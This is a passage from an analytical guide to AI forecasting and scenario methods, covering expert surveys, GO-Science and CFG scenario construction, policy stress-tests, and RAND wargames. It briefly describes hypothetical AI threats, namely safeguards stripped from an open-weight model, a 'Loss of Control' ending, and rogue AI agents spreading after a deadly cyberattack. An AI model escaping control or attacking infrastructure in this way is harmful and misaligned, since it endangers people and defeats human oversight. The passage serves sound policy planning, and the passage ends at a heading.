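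The median and the mean of the same survey can differ widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares the models' answers with those of 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question in 2023. The researchers' median was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. In the 2024 survey, the median for this question doubled to 10 per cent, while the mean rose only to 18.3 per cent. People prefer round numbers, so the median can jump from one round number to the next when a few respondents change their answers. Across all versions of the question, 51 per cent of the 2024 respondents gave at least 10 per cent, so the median only just reached that level.

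To estimate when HLMI will arrive, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) fits a curve to each person's answers, showing how the chance of HLMI grows over time, and then averages the curves. The published date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50 per cent, which may differ from the date the middle respondent would give. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 95, 45 and 15 per cent, the average is about 52 per cent, so the published date would be shortly before 2050. The middle person's own 50 per cent date would be after 2050.

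Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The team writes perhaps ten questions whose answers it knows but the experts don't. For each, the experts give a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90 per cent of the time. A well-calibrated expert would catch about nine of the ten answers. The chance that such an expert would catch four or fewer is about 1 in 7,000, so someone who does that badly is almost certainly overconfident. The weight is calculated as:

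weight = calibration score × information score, or zero if calibration is below a set minimum

The information score rewards narrow ranges, so experts can't score well by always giving very wide ones. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, re-examined 33 studies by calculating the weights from some of the test questions and checking them on the rest. Combinations using these weights scored better overall than equally weighted ones in 26 of the studies, but their calibration was somewhat worse.

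Studies can weight experts' forecasts by their accuracy on test questions, but for advanced AI it is hard to find test questions that resemble the one being forecast. An expert who knows last year's chip sales may have no special insight into whether machines will replace researchers. Weights based on such questions are reasonable for a forecast of computing costs in 2028, but for AGI it would be better to weight experts equally and publish every expert's answer.

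### When experts share the same opinion

Any average of experts' estimates falls between the lowest and the highest, which can be too cautious. Suppose two experts initially give an event a 50 per cent chance, and each then finds separate evidence that raises their estimate to 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. Someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. But if both experts had relied on the same article, the combined estimate would still be 80 per cent.

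The second case is common in AI, where many people rely on the same few charts, models and blogs. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*, a panel of *n* experts is worth only this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the errors of 20 experts have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average estimate is only about as accurate as the average of 1.9 independent experts. Even 1,580 respondents would be equivalent to only about two. A larger survey gives a more precise estimate of what researchers believe, but it does not correct any mistakes they share.

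Nobody knows how strongly experts' AGI forecasts are correlated, but a team can ask each expert which evidence influenced them most. If 15 out of 20 name METR's chart, their agreement mostly reflects one piece of evidence. Collecting first estimates privately keeps panel members from influencing each other's answers, but it can't remove the influences they already shared. Sarma and colleagues recommend including econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology, who might question assumptions that AI specialists share. This seems sensible but is untested for long-range AI forecasts.

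### A panel that answers repeatedly

AI Impacts surveys different people each time, so a change in the predicted date can reflect a change in opinion or in who replied. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, avoids this by questioning the same people regularly. Its members include computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy researchers, and the institute also questions superforecasters and the public. According to a Bloomberg article republished by Insider.gr (2026), the questions are specific and numerical so that the institute can measure the accuracy of the answers over time. However, panel members who stay for years may differ from those who leave, and answering regularly may change how they think.

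The results again vary by group. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71 per cent of the forecasts. For example, the experts' median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 18 per cent of American working hours in 2030, while the public's was 10 per cent. The median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies.

The panel's latest AGI forecasts date from April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median forecast year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

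It would be easy to report this as "experts expect AGI in 2050", but 2050 applies only to the futures in which AGI arrives this century. The chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

On these figures, AGI is more likely than not to arrive after 2050, if at all. A year and a half earlier, AI Impacts' respondents had given a date of 2042, even though their definition included physical work. The two projects asked different people different questions, so the later date isn't evidence that experts have become more cautious.

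The figure of 40 per cent is itself only approximate, because it multiplies two group medians. Take three imaginary experts:

| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance of AGI by 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Chance of AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 15% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80 and 50 per cent, and their product is 40 per cent. But when each expert's two figures are multiplied together, the median of the results is 16 per cent. The two methods can differ because an expert who gives the middle answer to one question may give an extreme answer to the other, which the group medians don't show. When the individual answers are available, it is better to multiply each expert's figures before taking the median.

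## Building scenarios

Expert panels usually judge one factor at a time, such as when a capability will arrive or how many jobs will be lost. A scenario combines several factors into one future. Even a short list of factors yields more combinations than a team can write up, and some make no sense. The team can either keep only two factors, or list every combination and remove most of them, or write one dated story in which each event leads to the next.

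### Two axes, four scenarios

In the simplest method, the team picks the two critical uncertainties that matter most to the client and describes two plausible extremes of each for the target year. Crossing them gives four combinations. The team names each one and writes an account of how the world could get there from today.

The research council that has to decide on doctoral places might draw up this grid for 2032:

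| | A few companies control the best AI | Universities can run it themselves |
|---|---|---|
| AI assists researchers | Research jobs drift towards companies | Universities hire much as before, but want different skills |
| AI completes two-week projects alone | Companies do more research with small staffs, and universities lose junior posts | Small university groups direct many AI projects and need more supervisors |

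People can understand such a grid in a minute and remember it in a meeting. This one also makes it harder to assume that more capable AI simply means fewer research jobs, because the two lower cells show different outcomes for those jobs.

The drawback of a two-axis grid is that it leaves out every other factor. This one omits research budgets, for example, though a deep cut to them could matter more to the council than either axis. If there are nine factors with two states each, every cell of the grid covers 128 combinations (2⁷) of the other seven. The writers will make assumptions about those seven as they fill in the story, and readers can't see what they assumed.

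The axes also have to be reasonably independent. If capable AI nearly always led to wide adoption, a grid of capability against adoption would have two almost empty corners, and the team would effectively have only one axis.

CFG wanted more than two dimensions, so it chose another way to construct its scenarios. The published set, *The future of AI*, still introduces them by two variables: whether automated research speeds up AI progress and whether a single developer dominates. This is a sensible compromise, because two axes can help readers find their way around scenarios built from many more factors.

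### Listing every combination

Morphological analysis keeps all the factors and reduces the number of combinations instead.

1. The team defines two or more states for each factor, with a threshold that separates them.
2. It compares the states in pairs and marks each pair that cannot hold together.
3. It removes every combination that contains a marked pair.
4. It groups the remaining combinations by similarity and chooses a few to write up.

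Comparing pairs of states takes much less work than checking every combination. Nine factors with two states each give 2⁹, or 512, combinations, but only 144 pairs of states. Ruling out one pair removes a quarter of all the combinations.

The main advantage is that the list includes futures nobody on the team would have raised in a free discussion, and the team needs a reason to remove one. However, each combination describes only the world in the target year, so the team still has to work out how that world could come about. Thresholds also hide differences of degree. CFG, for instance, counts the American lead over China as narrow if it is less than a year, so leads of one month and 11 months fall into the same state, while a lead of 13 months falls into the other.

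### How the British office got from 32 to five

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) made the first British set of scenarios in 2023 and documented it in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). GO-Science identified 27 uncertainties through research and workshops and grouped them into five: capability, access to AI systems, safety, use, and geopolitics. It then described two extreme outcomes for each of the five. It calls this an "unrealistically binary simplification", which it needed to keep the number of scenarios manageable.

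Five factors with two extremes each give 2⁵, or 32, combinations. The office tested the outcomes against each other in 40 pairs and removed the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted, and the office kept five that it considered diverse and interesting enough. The office does not say how many of its more than 70 experts voted.

A team can make the first reduction with a handful of judgements. Excluding one pair of extremes removes eight of the 32 combinations. If the five factors are called A to E, a team could exclude one extreme of A with one of B, the same extreme of B with one of C, and so on to E. Those four exclusions would leave 13 combinations. The office's account of its method does not list the pairs the office excluded, so outsiders can't repeat the step or object to a particular exclusion.

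Another problem with the vote is that five similar scenarios could win if experts vote for scenarios individually rather than as a set. There are only 1,287 ways to choose five scenarios from 13, so a computer could find the set whose members differ most. Experts could then discuss whether to change it.

Once the office had its five, it brought back the detail and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every factor.

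| Factor (2023 set) | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Unpredictable Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Open access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Level of use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Cooperation between countries | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

No scenario scores above 3 for cooperation, so the set contains no future in which countries work closely together. GO-Science deliberately left out largely favourable scenarios because most of the experts it consulted thought that reaching one would require government action, which the scenarios exclude. The omission is consistent with that exclusion, but it means the set offers little help to a department planning how to respond to favourable developments.

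### What changed in 2026

For the update, the Government Office for Science reviewed the five uncertainties and kept them with small changes. In response to peer review, it separated labour displacement from adoption, so that the level of AI use is no longer a proxy for the effect on jobs. It also moved constraints such as computing power and data from the access factor to capability, and renamed several factors. To better balance risks and opportunities, it added "Augmented Growth", the only scenario with entirely new themes.

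Each of the six factors now has a scale from 1 to 5 with a written description of both ends. The ends are plausible outcomes for 2030, so a 1 for adoption still means widespread use, and a 5 for security still allows some malicious use. The middle of the scale has no description, so two people could easily give the same future a 3 and a 4. A larger shape on the radar charts that display the scores does not mean a better future, because a 5 is good for security but mostly not for labour displacement.

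Six factors with two extremes each would give 64 combinations, and using all five points on each scale would give 15,625. The office does not report a new count of combinations. It used the revised scales as a framework, rewrote the scenarios from new evidence, and tested them in workshops and peer review. The 2026 scenarios therefore relied more on judgement than the term "morphological analysis" might suggest.

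The office groups the five scenarios by how fast AI develops. Progress slows in two, continues in two and takes off in one. The only take-off scenario also has weak security, little cooperation and concentrated control, so none of the five shows very rapid progress under better conditions. CFG, by contrast, gives its take-off scenario two endings, "The Cognitive Revolution" and "Loss of Control".

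The office acknowledges several limits in its scenarios. No separate factor covers effects on society such as loneliness, inequality and job quality. Shortages of energy, data or computing power might restrict widespread use in many futures, and public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption. The office also generally assumes that higher capability brings higher adoption, because more reliable systems have more uses and earn more trust. It concedes that legal, cultural or organisational barriers could keep adoption low even if capability is high. Fewer people would then lose their jobs.

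Its earlier work includes such a case, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which scored 5 for capability and 2 for use. No scenario in the 2026 set has a similar combination, so a department whose plans depend on fast adoption should probably write such a scenario itself.

### How CFG got from 512 to ten

CFG began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI. It kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible and dropped those it considered mainly causes or consequences of the others. For example, it dropped a public backlash as a cause and job losses as a consequence of how autonomous AI systems become. It then turned each remaining factor into a yes-or-no statement, which gives 512 combinations.

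CFG published four rules for removing combinations. In these rules, scalable alignment is a method that keeps AI systems pursuing their developer's goals even when people can no longer judge the systems' work. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, and guardrails are sufficient if they prevent large-scale misuse.

| Factors | What the rules remove, as coded | Left |
|---|---|---|
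| Automated AI research, scalable alignment, escalating US–China rivalry | No automated research and no alignment method; rivalry without automated research | 5 of 8 |
| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead, multilateral agreement | A front-runner and a narrow lead without an agreement | 7 of 8 |
| Powerful open-weight models, guardrails | Open-weight models without sufficient guardrails | 3 of 4 |
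| Economically useful AI agents | Nothing | 2 of 2 |

No factor appears in more than one row, so the numbers multiply:

5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210

CFG does not state this total of 210, but it follows from the published rules. That is far too many futures to write up, so much work remained.

The open-weight rule has an error. CFG says it wanted to focus on futures in which people misuse powerful open-weight models, because these matter more for policy, so it meant to exclude open-weight models without large-scale misuse. The code does the opposite and excludes open-weight models combined with insufficient guardrails. CFG also defines the guardrails factor in terms of closed models and biological design tools, so it may not be the right factor for this rule.

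Counting the combinations would not reveal the mistake, because either version of the rule removes one in four and leaves 210. However, 70 of those 210 would differ between the versions. The published scenarios follow the explanation rather than the rule as coded, which would have excluded "Decentralised mayhem". In that scenario, a research collective breaks the safeguards of a powerful open-weight model, uncensored copies spread, and hackers use them to attack companies and local governments.

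In the front-runner rule, by contrast, the code is mostly right but the explanation is wrong. In the list of factors, a "narrow" American lead over China means less than one year, but in the explanation of the rule, it means at least one year. Under the explanation's definition, the rule would exclude an American developer that is a year ahead of everyone, which is possible. Under the list's definition, the rule makes sense for an American front-runner, which can't be a year ahead of all competitors and less than a year ahead of the Chinese ones. But it also removes any future in which a Chinese developer is a year ahead, since the American lead would be below one year there too. CFG may consider that future implausible, but it doesn't give that as a reason.

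A third rule removes the slow futures without an alignment method, because CFG considers alignment less critical if AI never automates AI research. This has the odd effect that researchers have solved alignment in every slow future left on the list. CFG could have avoided this by merging the slow futures with and without an alignment method and marking alignment as irrelevant in them.

These slips don't discredit the scenarios, which went through months of later revision, but they are a reason to have someone outside the team check the rules. One person can write each rule in words and another can code it from the words alone, and then they can compare their lists of surviving combinations. CFG deserves credit for printing its rules, which lets readers find such errors.

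CFG made the next cut through discussion, aiming for about ten typical futures so as not to overwhelm readers. One of them combined automated AI research, a narrow American lead and no treaty, conditions that fit 24 of the 210 combinations. The team merged variants when it judged that differences in other factors, such as open-weight models, would not change the policy implications. Another team could reasonably have grouped the combinations differently.

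Expert reviewers then changed the scenarios. CFG had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but the reviewers described a long standoff between several powers as another possibility, which became a second ending. The final set has five scenarios with two endings each. These ten futures differ slightly from the ten that the grouping produced.

### Scoring whether a future holds together

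A pair test checks only whether two states can occur together. In many scenarios every pair is possible, but several influences together work against one of the states. Cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, accounts for these combined influences. Experts score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 to +3. The method then adds up the scores each state receives from the rest of the scenario. A scenario is consistent if no factor has another state with a higher total.

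The example below uses invented scores to test the British assumption about capability and adoption. To keep it small, we assume that nothing influences capability. The effects on narrow adoption and low trust are the same as the effects on their opposites, with the sign reversed.

| If this is true | Effect on wide adoption | Effect on high public trust |
|---|---|---|
| Capability grows slowly | −1 | +1 |
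| Capability grows fast | +2 | −2 |
| Adoption is narrow | – | −1 |
| Adoption is wide | – | +1 |
| Trust is low | −3 | – |
| Trust is high | +2 | – |

For example, a scenario might combine fast capability growth, wide adoption and high trust. Wide adoption receives +2 from capability and +2 from trust, which total +4, so it fits. High trust receives −2 from capability and +1 from adoption, which total −1. Low trust would therefore score +1 and fit better, so the scenario fails, even though none of its pairs is impossible.

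Three of the eight combinations pass:

- fast capability, narrow adoption and low trust
- slow capability, wide adoption and high trust
- slow capability, narrow adoption and low trust

With these scores, fast progress goes with narrow adoption, the combination missing from the 2026 British set. Suppose the experts decide that low trust hinders adoption only slightly and change its score from −3 to −1. Fast progress with wide adoption and low trust then passes, and fast progress with narrow adoption fails. In this small model, the assumption that capability brings adoption depends on a single score.

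The scores are still opinions, and adding them assumes that influences don't reinforce or block one another in more complicated ways. The method also doesn't address timing. It is useful because people who disagree about a scenario can find the score they disagree about. GO-Science's 2023 impact mapping was similar in that it compared every outcome with every other, but the office's description of its method includes no scores.

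### One dated story

A team can also start from the present rather than from combinations. It writes what happens in the next few months, asks how companies, governments and the public would respond, and continues until the target year. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues used this method in *AI 2027* (April 2025), which describes a future in which AI takes over AI research. Four people wrote the events and the alternative endings, drawing on trend extrapolation, expert feedback and more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of participants. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging.

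Putting dates on events makes writers notice consequences that can be hidden by a list of factors or a grid with "open models: yes or no" on one axis. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* gives an example. In the AI 2027 scenario, the best open models are one or two years behind the leading companies, and the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, also takes one or two years. Open models would therefore reach the level at which the explosion began only when it was nearly over, so they could do little to balance the power of the leading company. The article also points out that companies would probably release few new models during the explosion, because they would rather use their computing power to go faster. The public might see little change while the most important progress happened inside one company.

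A concrete story is also easier to criticise. A reader can point to the month in which a government does something implausible, or change one event and see how much of the rest still makes sense. Dated events can also be proved wrong later. *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's 2021 story put American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024, but that they came in late 2022.

Critics usually object that people mistake a vivid story for a forecast. Each added detail makes a story seem more lifelike but lowers its probability. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, chance of happening. It may still be more likely than any other equally detailed story. Readers seldom do this multiplication, and surveys of AI researchers have found higher estimates of the probability of extinction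 when the question named a specific cause.

*AI 2027* makes a claim about likelihood, so it is fair to treat it as a kind of forecast. Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that it was a "scenario forecast", one of many possible futures but the one that seemed most likely to its authors. The title also contains a year, although the introduction is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Readers go wrong when they take "most likely" to mean "likely", because the most likely of many possible futures can still be improbable.

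The more serious weakness for a government is that a single story gives it only one future to prepare for. A writer who always chooses the most likely next event will also leave out most wars, recessions and accidents, because each one is unlikely in any given month, even though at least one major surprise is quite likely over five years. Kokotajlo said that with unlimited time the team would have written a range of futures. A small team could instead find the step that reviewers doubt most and write a second story in which that step goes differently.

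In CFG's storyline for its "Plateau" scenario, an invented company called FrontierAI begins a training run in early 2027 with five times more computation than any public model. If the result is modest, investors leave and cheap, useful AI spreads slowly. If the run succeeds, researchers take the secrets to rival firms, and within months one of those firms releases the open-weight model that leads to "Decentralised mayhem".

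### Building AI and society separately

Most AI scenarios mix technical and social developments, which makes it hard to tell what causes what. In "Slow Burn", for instance, a stock market correction in 2028 affects the British economy at the same time as AI progress slows, so readers can't isolate the effect of slow AI progress.

Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024) propose a "dual approach" in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*. A team first writes a varied set of scenarios for the context, using any method. The context can be the whole world or a single organisation. The team separately writes scenarios of how AI might develop, then "injects" each AI scenario into each context scenario and asks what would happen.

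A technology scenario needs a date and a setting before anyone can work out the technology's effects. A thought experiment about the atomic bomb shows why. Physicists developed the bomb in the 1940s, and the United States used it at the end of a world war. If the same weapon had been ready in the early 1930s, it would have arrived during an economic depression, while Germany and Japan were preparing to expand. The consequences would have been very different, though nobody can say exactly how.

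Virmajoki and Laakkonen apply the method to universities, using the example of software that groups research papers by topic and so finds links between distant fields. If a university already encourages work across disciplines, the software could speed up collaboration and help new fields form. If departments guard their boundaries, few people will use it. Even in the first case, the software would not change a career system that rewards publication within one discipline.

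The example ends in an ordinary two-by-two grid, so the new part is the preparation. People who know universities can write the contexts without predicting AI, and the team can reuse those contexts when the AI scenarios go out of date. Timing also becomes easier to study. The research council could inject the same capability, AI that completes two-week projects alone, in 2028 into a university system with growing budgets and in 2032 into one that has just made deep cuts.

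The approach is weakest when AI is powerful enough to reshape society, because writing the contexts first assumes that one can describe society without AI. That assumption is reasonable for a university in three years' time, but hardly for a labour market in 2040 if machines can do most office work. Virmajoki and Laakkonen recognise that AI and its setting shape each other, and they ask for a check that each combination is plausible, as well as each scenario. This can take a lot of work, since five AI scenarios and four contexts already give 20 combinations.

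### Testing a finished set

Whichever method a team uses to build its scenarios, it should test them before anyone relies on them. People who did not write the text should check it for consistency. They can score the factors against one another, as in the matrix above, and then read the story for claims that seem to clash. For example, "Slow Burn" has less money for safety research but a security score of 4 out of 5, so a reviewer should ask how both can be true. The scenario's explanation is that AI also helps defenders find and repair software flaws.

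The scenarios should also differ in more than their titles. A team can roughly measure this by adding up the differences between two scenarios' scores on each factor. In the 2023 British set, the largest possible difference was 20 points. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "AI Disappoints" are 13 points apart. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and the "Wild West" are only 5 apart, as are "AI Disrupts the Workforce" and "Knife's Edge". A small difference is acceptable if it falls on the factor the client cares about. Otherwise, the team could merge the two scenarios and use the space for a future it has left out.

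CFG added yearly figures to its stories to make them easier to compare. The largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in "Plateau" and 3.5-fold in "Take-off", with growth slowing over time in both. CFG derived these figures largely from the stories, so they show how the scenarios differ but are not evidence that any of them is realistic.

Each development in a scenario needs a cause that readers can trace, so that they know what to watch for. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" share the lowest capability score in the 2026 set, but for different reasons. In the first, progress slows because of limited computing power, poor data for specialised work and the limits of current AI designs. In the second, a geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. An official who wants early warning would watch research results for the first scenario, and shipping and export controls for the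 second.

Finally, the scenarios have to cover whatever the client's decision depends on. CFG had good reasons to treat job losses as a consequence of other factors, but a labour ministry using its scenarios would have to work out the losses for every ending. The research council would have a similar task with "Slow Burn", where AI mainly displaces junior staff or leads firms to hire fewer of them, which may matter more to doctoral students than the total number of jobs. The council should therefore add an estimate of entry-level research posts to each scenario before using any of them.

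## Testing policies against scenarios and in exercises

Once the scenarios cover the factors a decision depends on, the client can test its plans against them. Officials can do this on paper by checking a plan's assumptions against one scenario at a time. They can also act out the decision in a simulated crisis, which is more useful when nobody has a plan yet.

### A stress test step by step

British civil servants call testing a policy against scenarios on paper "policy stress-testing" or "wind tunnelling". New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet advises officials to ask what might "break" the policy, so the policy must be detailed enough for a scenario to show where it fails. A promise to "support workers through change" would pass in any scenario because it doesn't commit the ministry to any particular action.

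Take the labour ministry that is considering a long retraining programme for clerical staff. Its officials first write down what has to be true for the programme to work:

- There are office jobs to retrain for.
- The people who need help have lost a clerical job.
- Demand grows slowly enough for colleges to add places.
- Taxes on wages cover the cost.

Officials then ask of each scenario, as the Government Office for Science suggests, "if the world looked like this, what would it mean for my area?" The office's *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024) is a blank grid for recording the answers, with a row for each policy option and a column for each scenario. Officials mark each cell "Robust", "Modify" or "Will not work". The illustrative version below tests one option and adds the assumption that fails, because officials need more than a rating to know what to change.

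| Scenario | Rating | What fails | Possible revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Modify | Many firms only hire fewer juniors, so some people who need help never had a job to lose | Admit first-time job seekers |
| Open Frontier | Modify | Demand outgrows the colleges | Agree on extra places in advance |
| Augmented Growth | Robust | Nothing, if courses keep up with new roles | Review courses every year |
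| Transformation Economy | Will not work | Too few office jobs remain, and wage taxes shrink | Move money to income support |
| Take-Off | Will not work | AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive work | Move money to income support |

The least expected result comes from "Slow Burn", where few people lose their jobs but the programme would turn away school leavers whom no firm will hire. After revising the programme, officials should run it through all five scenarios again, because a change that fixes a problem in one can create one in another. Extra college places, for example, would go unfilled in "Slow Burn".

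The British scenarios leave out UK government action, so the ministry must also work out how its policy would change each one. A large wage subsidy might keep enough people in work that "Transformation Economy" no longer unfolds as written. The Government Office for Science adds that the real future could move from one scenario into another. In its outlook to 2040 for "Slow Burn", slow progress makes it more likely that a sudden breakthrough will later surprise institutions. If that happened, a ministry that had closed its programme after a few calm years would have to rebuild it quickly. Officials can also test the programme against shocks, for instance by asking what would happen if the stock market correction of 2028 cut tax revenue in its first year.

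DPMC warns that people are prone to confirmation bias when they apply their own policies to scenarios. One precaution is to have people who did not write the policy rate it. Before any discussion, each rater can assume that the policy has failed in a given scenario and write down how.

### Indicators and triggers

Officials also need to know which scenario is getting closer. A useful indicator differs between scenarios. The share of firms that use AI is a poor one, because it stays high or rises in all five British futures. The ministry could instead track redundancies among experienced clerical staff together with vacancies in new kinds of office work. Both stay low in "Slow Burn". "Augmented Growth" has many new vacancies, while "Transformation Economy" has many redundancies but few new vacancies.

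An indicator must also change early enough to inform the decision it is meant for. The ministry can use observed job losses to decide when to pay income support, but they come too late for deciding whether to build the payment system. The ministry needs an earlier sign for that decision, such as large employers' staffing plans.

Indicators must also be measurable. One trigger that Sarma and colleagues propose is an AI system that can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, but METR's original tasks could only measure up to 16 hours reliably. Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signals and checking them more than once a year.

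A written trigger should state the source, the threshold, the person responsible and the response. One might read, "If redundancies among clerical staff with five years' experience exceed 3 per cent in two successive quarters, the director of employment policy will recommend within 60 days whether to move money to income support." This trigger starts a review rather than the policy, so officials can check whether something other than AI caused the redundancies.

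### Choosing when no policy is best everywhere

A stress test often leaves several options, each with different weaknesses. Suppose the ministry can wait, monitor (follow the indicators and draft a plan), or prepare fully by building the income support system now. The invented payoffs below show how well each option turns out under slow, continued and accelerated AI progress. The figures in brackets are regrets:

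regret = best payoff available in that scenario − payoff of the chosen option

| Option | Slow | Continued | Accelerated | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 (0) | 4 (3) | 0 (8) | 8 |
| Monitor | 8 (2) | 7 (0) | 5 (3) | 3 |
| Prepare fully | 3 (7) | 7 (0) | 8 (0) | 7 |

If the ministry wants to minimize its largest possible regret, it should monitor. This decision rule, called minimax regret, needs no probabilities, which makes it attractive when experts can't agree on any.

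Someone who is willing to state probabilities can calculate expected values instead. If *s*, *c* and *a* are the chances of slow, continued and accelerated progress, the three options are worth:

- waiting: 10*s* + 4*c*
- monitoring: 8*s* + 7*c* + 5*a*
- full preparation: 3*s* + 7*c* + 8*a*

With equal chances, these come to 4.7, 6.7 and 6, so monitoring wins again. Waiting wins only if 2*s* > 3*c* + 5*a*. Since the chances add up to 1, *s* must exceed 0.6 + 0.4*a*. If accelerated progress has a 10 per cent chance, slow progress would need a chance above 64 per cent. Full preparation wins if 3*a* > 5*s*. If slow progress has a 15 per cent chance, accelerated progress would need a chance above 25 per cent. Two officials can therefore disagree a good deal about the probabilities and still choose the same option.

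The result is more sensitive to some of the payoffs. Monitoring scores 5 under accelerated progress only if the ministry acts on the warning. If there is an even chance that the ministry does nothing, and doing nothing is as bad as waiting, the score falls to 2.5. Monitoring still has the smallest maximum regret, but full preparation now has the higher expected value if the scenarios are equally likely, at 6 against 5.8. If accelerated progress would instead be a disaster for an unprepared country, so that waiting scores −20 and monitoring −5, their largest regrets become 28 and 13, and minimax regret selects full preparation.

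Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the result of minimax regret. For example, a fourth option in the original table could be to close the ministry's existing AI unit and spend the money elsewhere, with payoffs of 17, 0 and −5. Its largest regret is 13, but it raises the best payoff under slow progress to 17. This raises the largest regret from monitoring to 9, while the figure for waiting stays at 8, so the rule now selects waiting. Officials should therefore agree on the list of serious options before they calculate anything, and should not rely on the rule if small changes to the list reverse its answer.

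Analysts can't settle the payoffs alone. As Sarma and colleagues point out, two decision-makers who accept the same forecast may still choose differently because their values, constraints and tolerance for risk differ. Asking each of them to fill in the table separately often helps, since that shows whether they disagree about the future or about how bad each outcome would be.

### Acting out a crisis

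RAND's "Day After" exercises put participants in charge of responding to a crisis that has already begun. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, RAND had used the method to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to attacks on information systems. Its current series, Day After AGI, deals with crises involving advanced AI.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains how such an exercise works. The designers start with what they want to learn: which judgements participants struggle to make, which capabilities they lack, and which plans somebody should have written beforehand. They set the crisis 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise much like the present. They recruit at least ten people with varied careers, including officials who know little about AI, because such officials would help make decisions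 in a real crisis.

The session lasts two hours and requires no preparation. Participants play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them, and they discuss what to recommend. In the first turn of "Robot Insurgency", a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

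The debrief starts in the room, where the facilitator asks participants to reconsider their earlier decisions. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to find what could have prevented it. Analysts later compare the notes from all the sessions and identify the questions that decisions depended on.

Smith and colleagues ran this exercise four times with 50 people in total. The participants' main difficulty was that the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If China was responsible, they wanted to deter it from further action around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to stop the AI from spreading. They therefore wanted better ways to trace an attack and looked for steps that would make sense whoever was behind it, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

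In "Two Moonshots", a scenario about a race for AGI, participants first learn that China is starting a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six sessions, in which participants disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who expected a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

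The exercises published in 2026 cover other dangers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions in which 119 participants responded to a simulated pandemic that followed the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials per session played cabinet members whose government had funded an AI model that criminals were now using for cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model appeared, and the government lost the influence it had over the first developer. The paper reports that the officials had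 no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one instead of responding. This is a good argument for writing triggers in advance.

### A longer game with rival teams

The RAND participants are all on the same side, whereas teams in Intelligence Rising play competing governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 players. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI technologies without knowing what the others have chosen, and it can keep its own choices secret. The facilitator then decides what happens based on each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength, and sometimes rolls a die.

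Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events, and it often ruined the plans of teams that had neglected security. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate. No team delayed the release of the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game and many players knew about the risks.

### How much the exercises can prove

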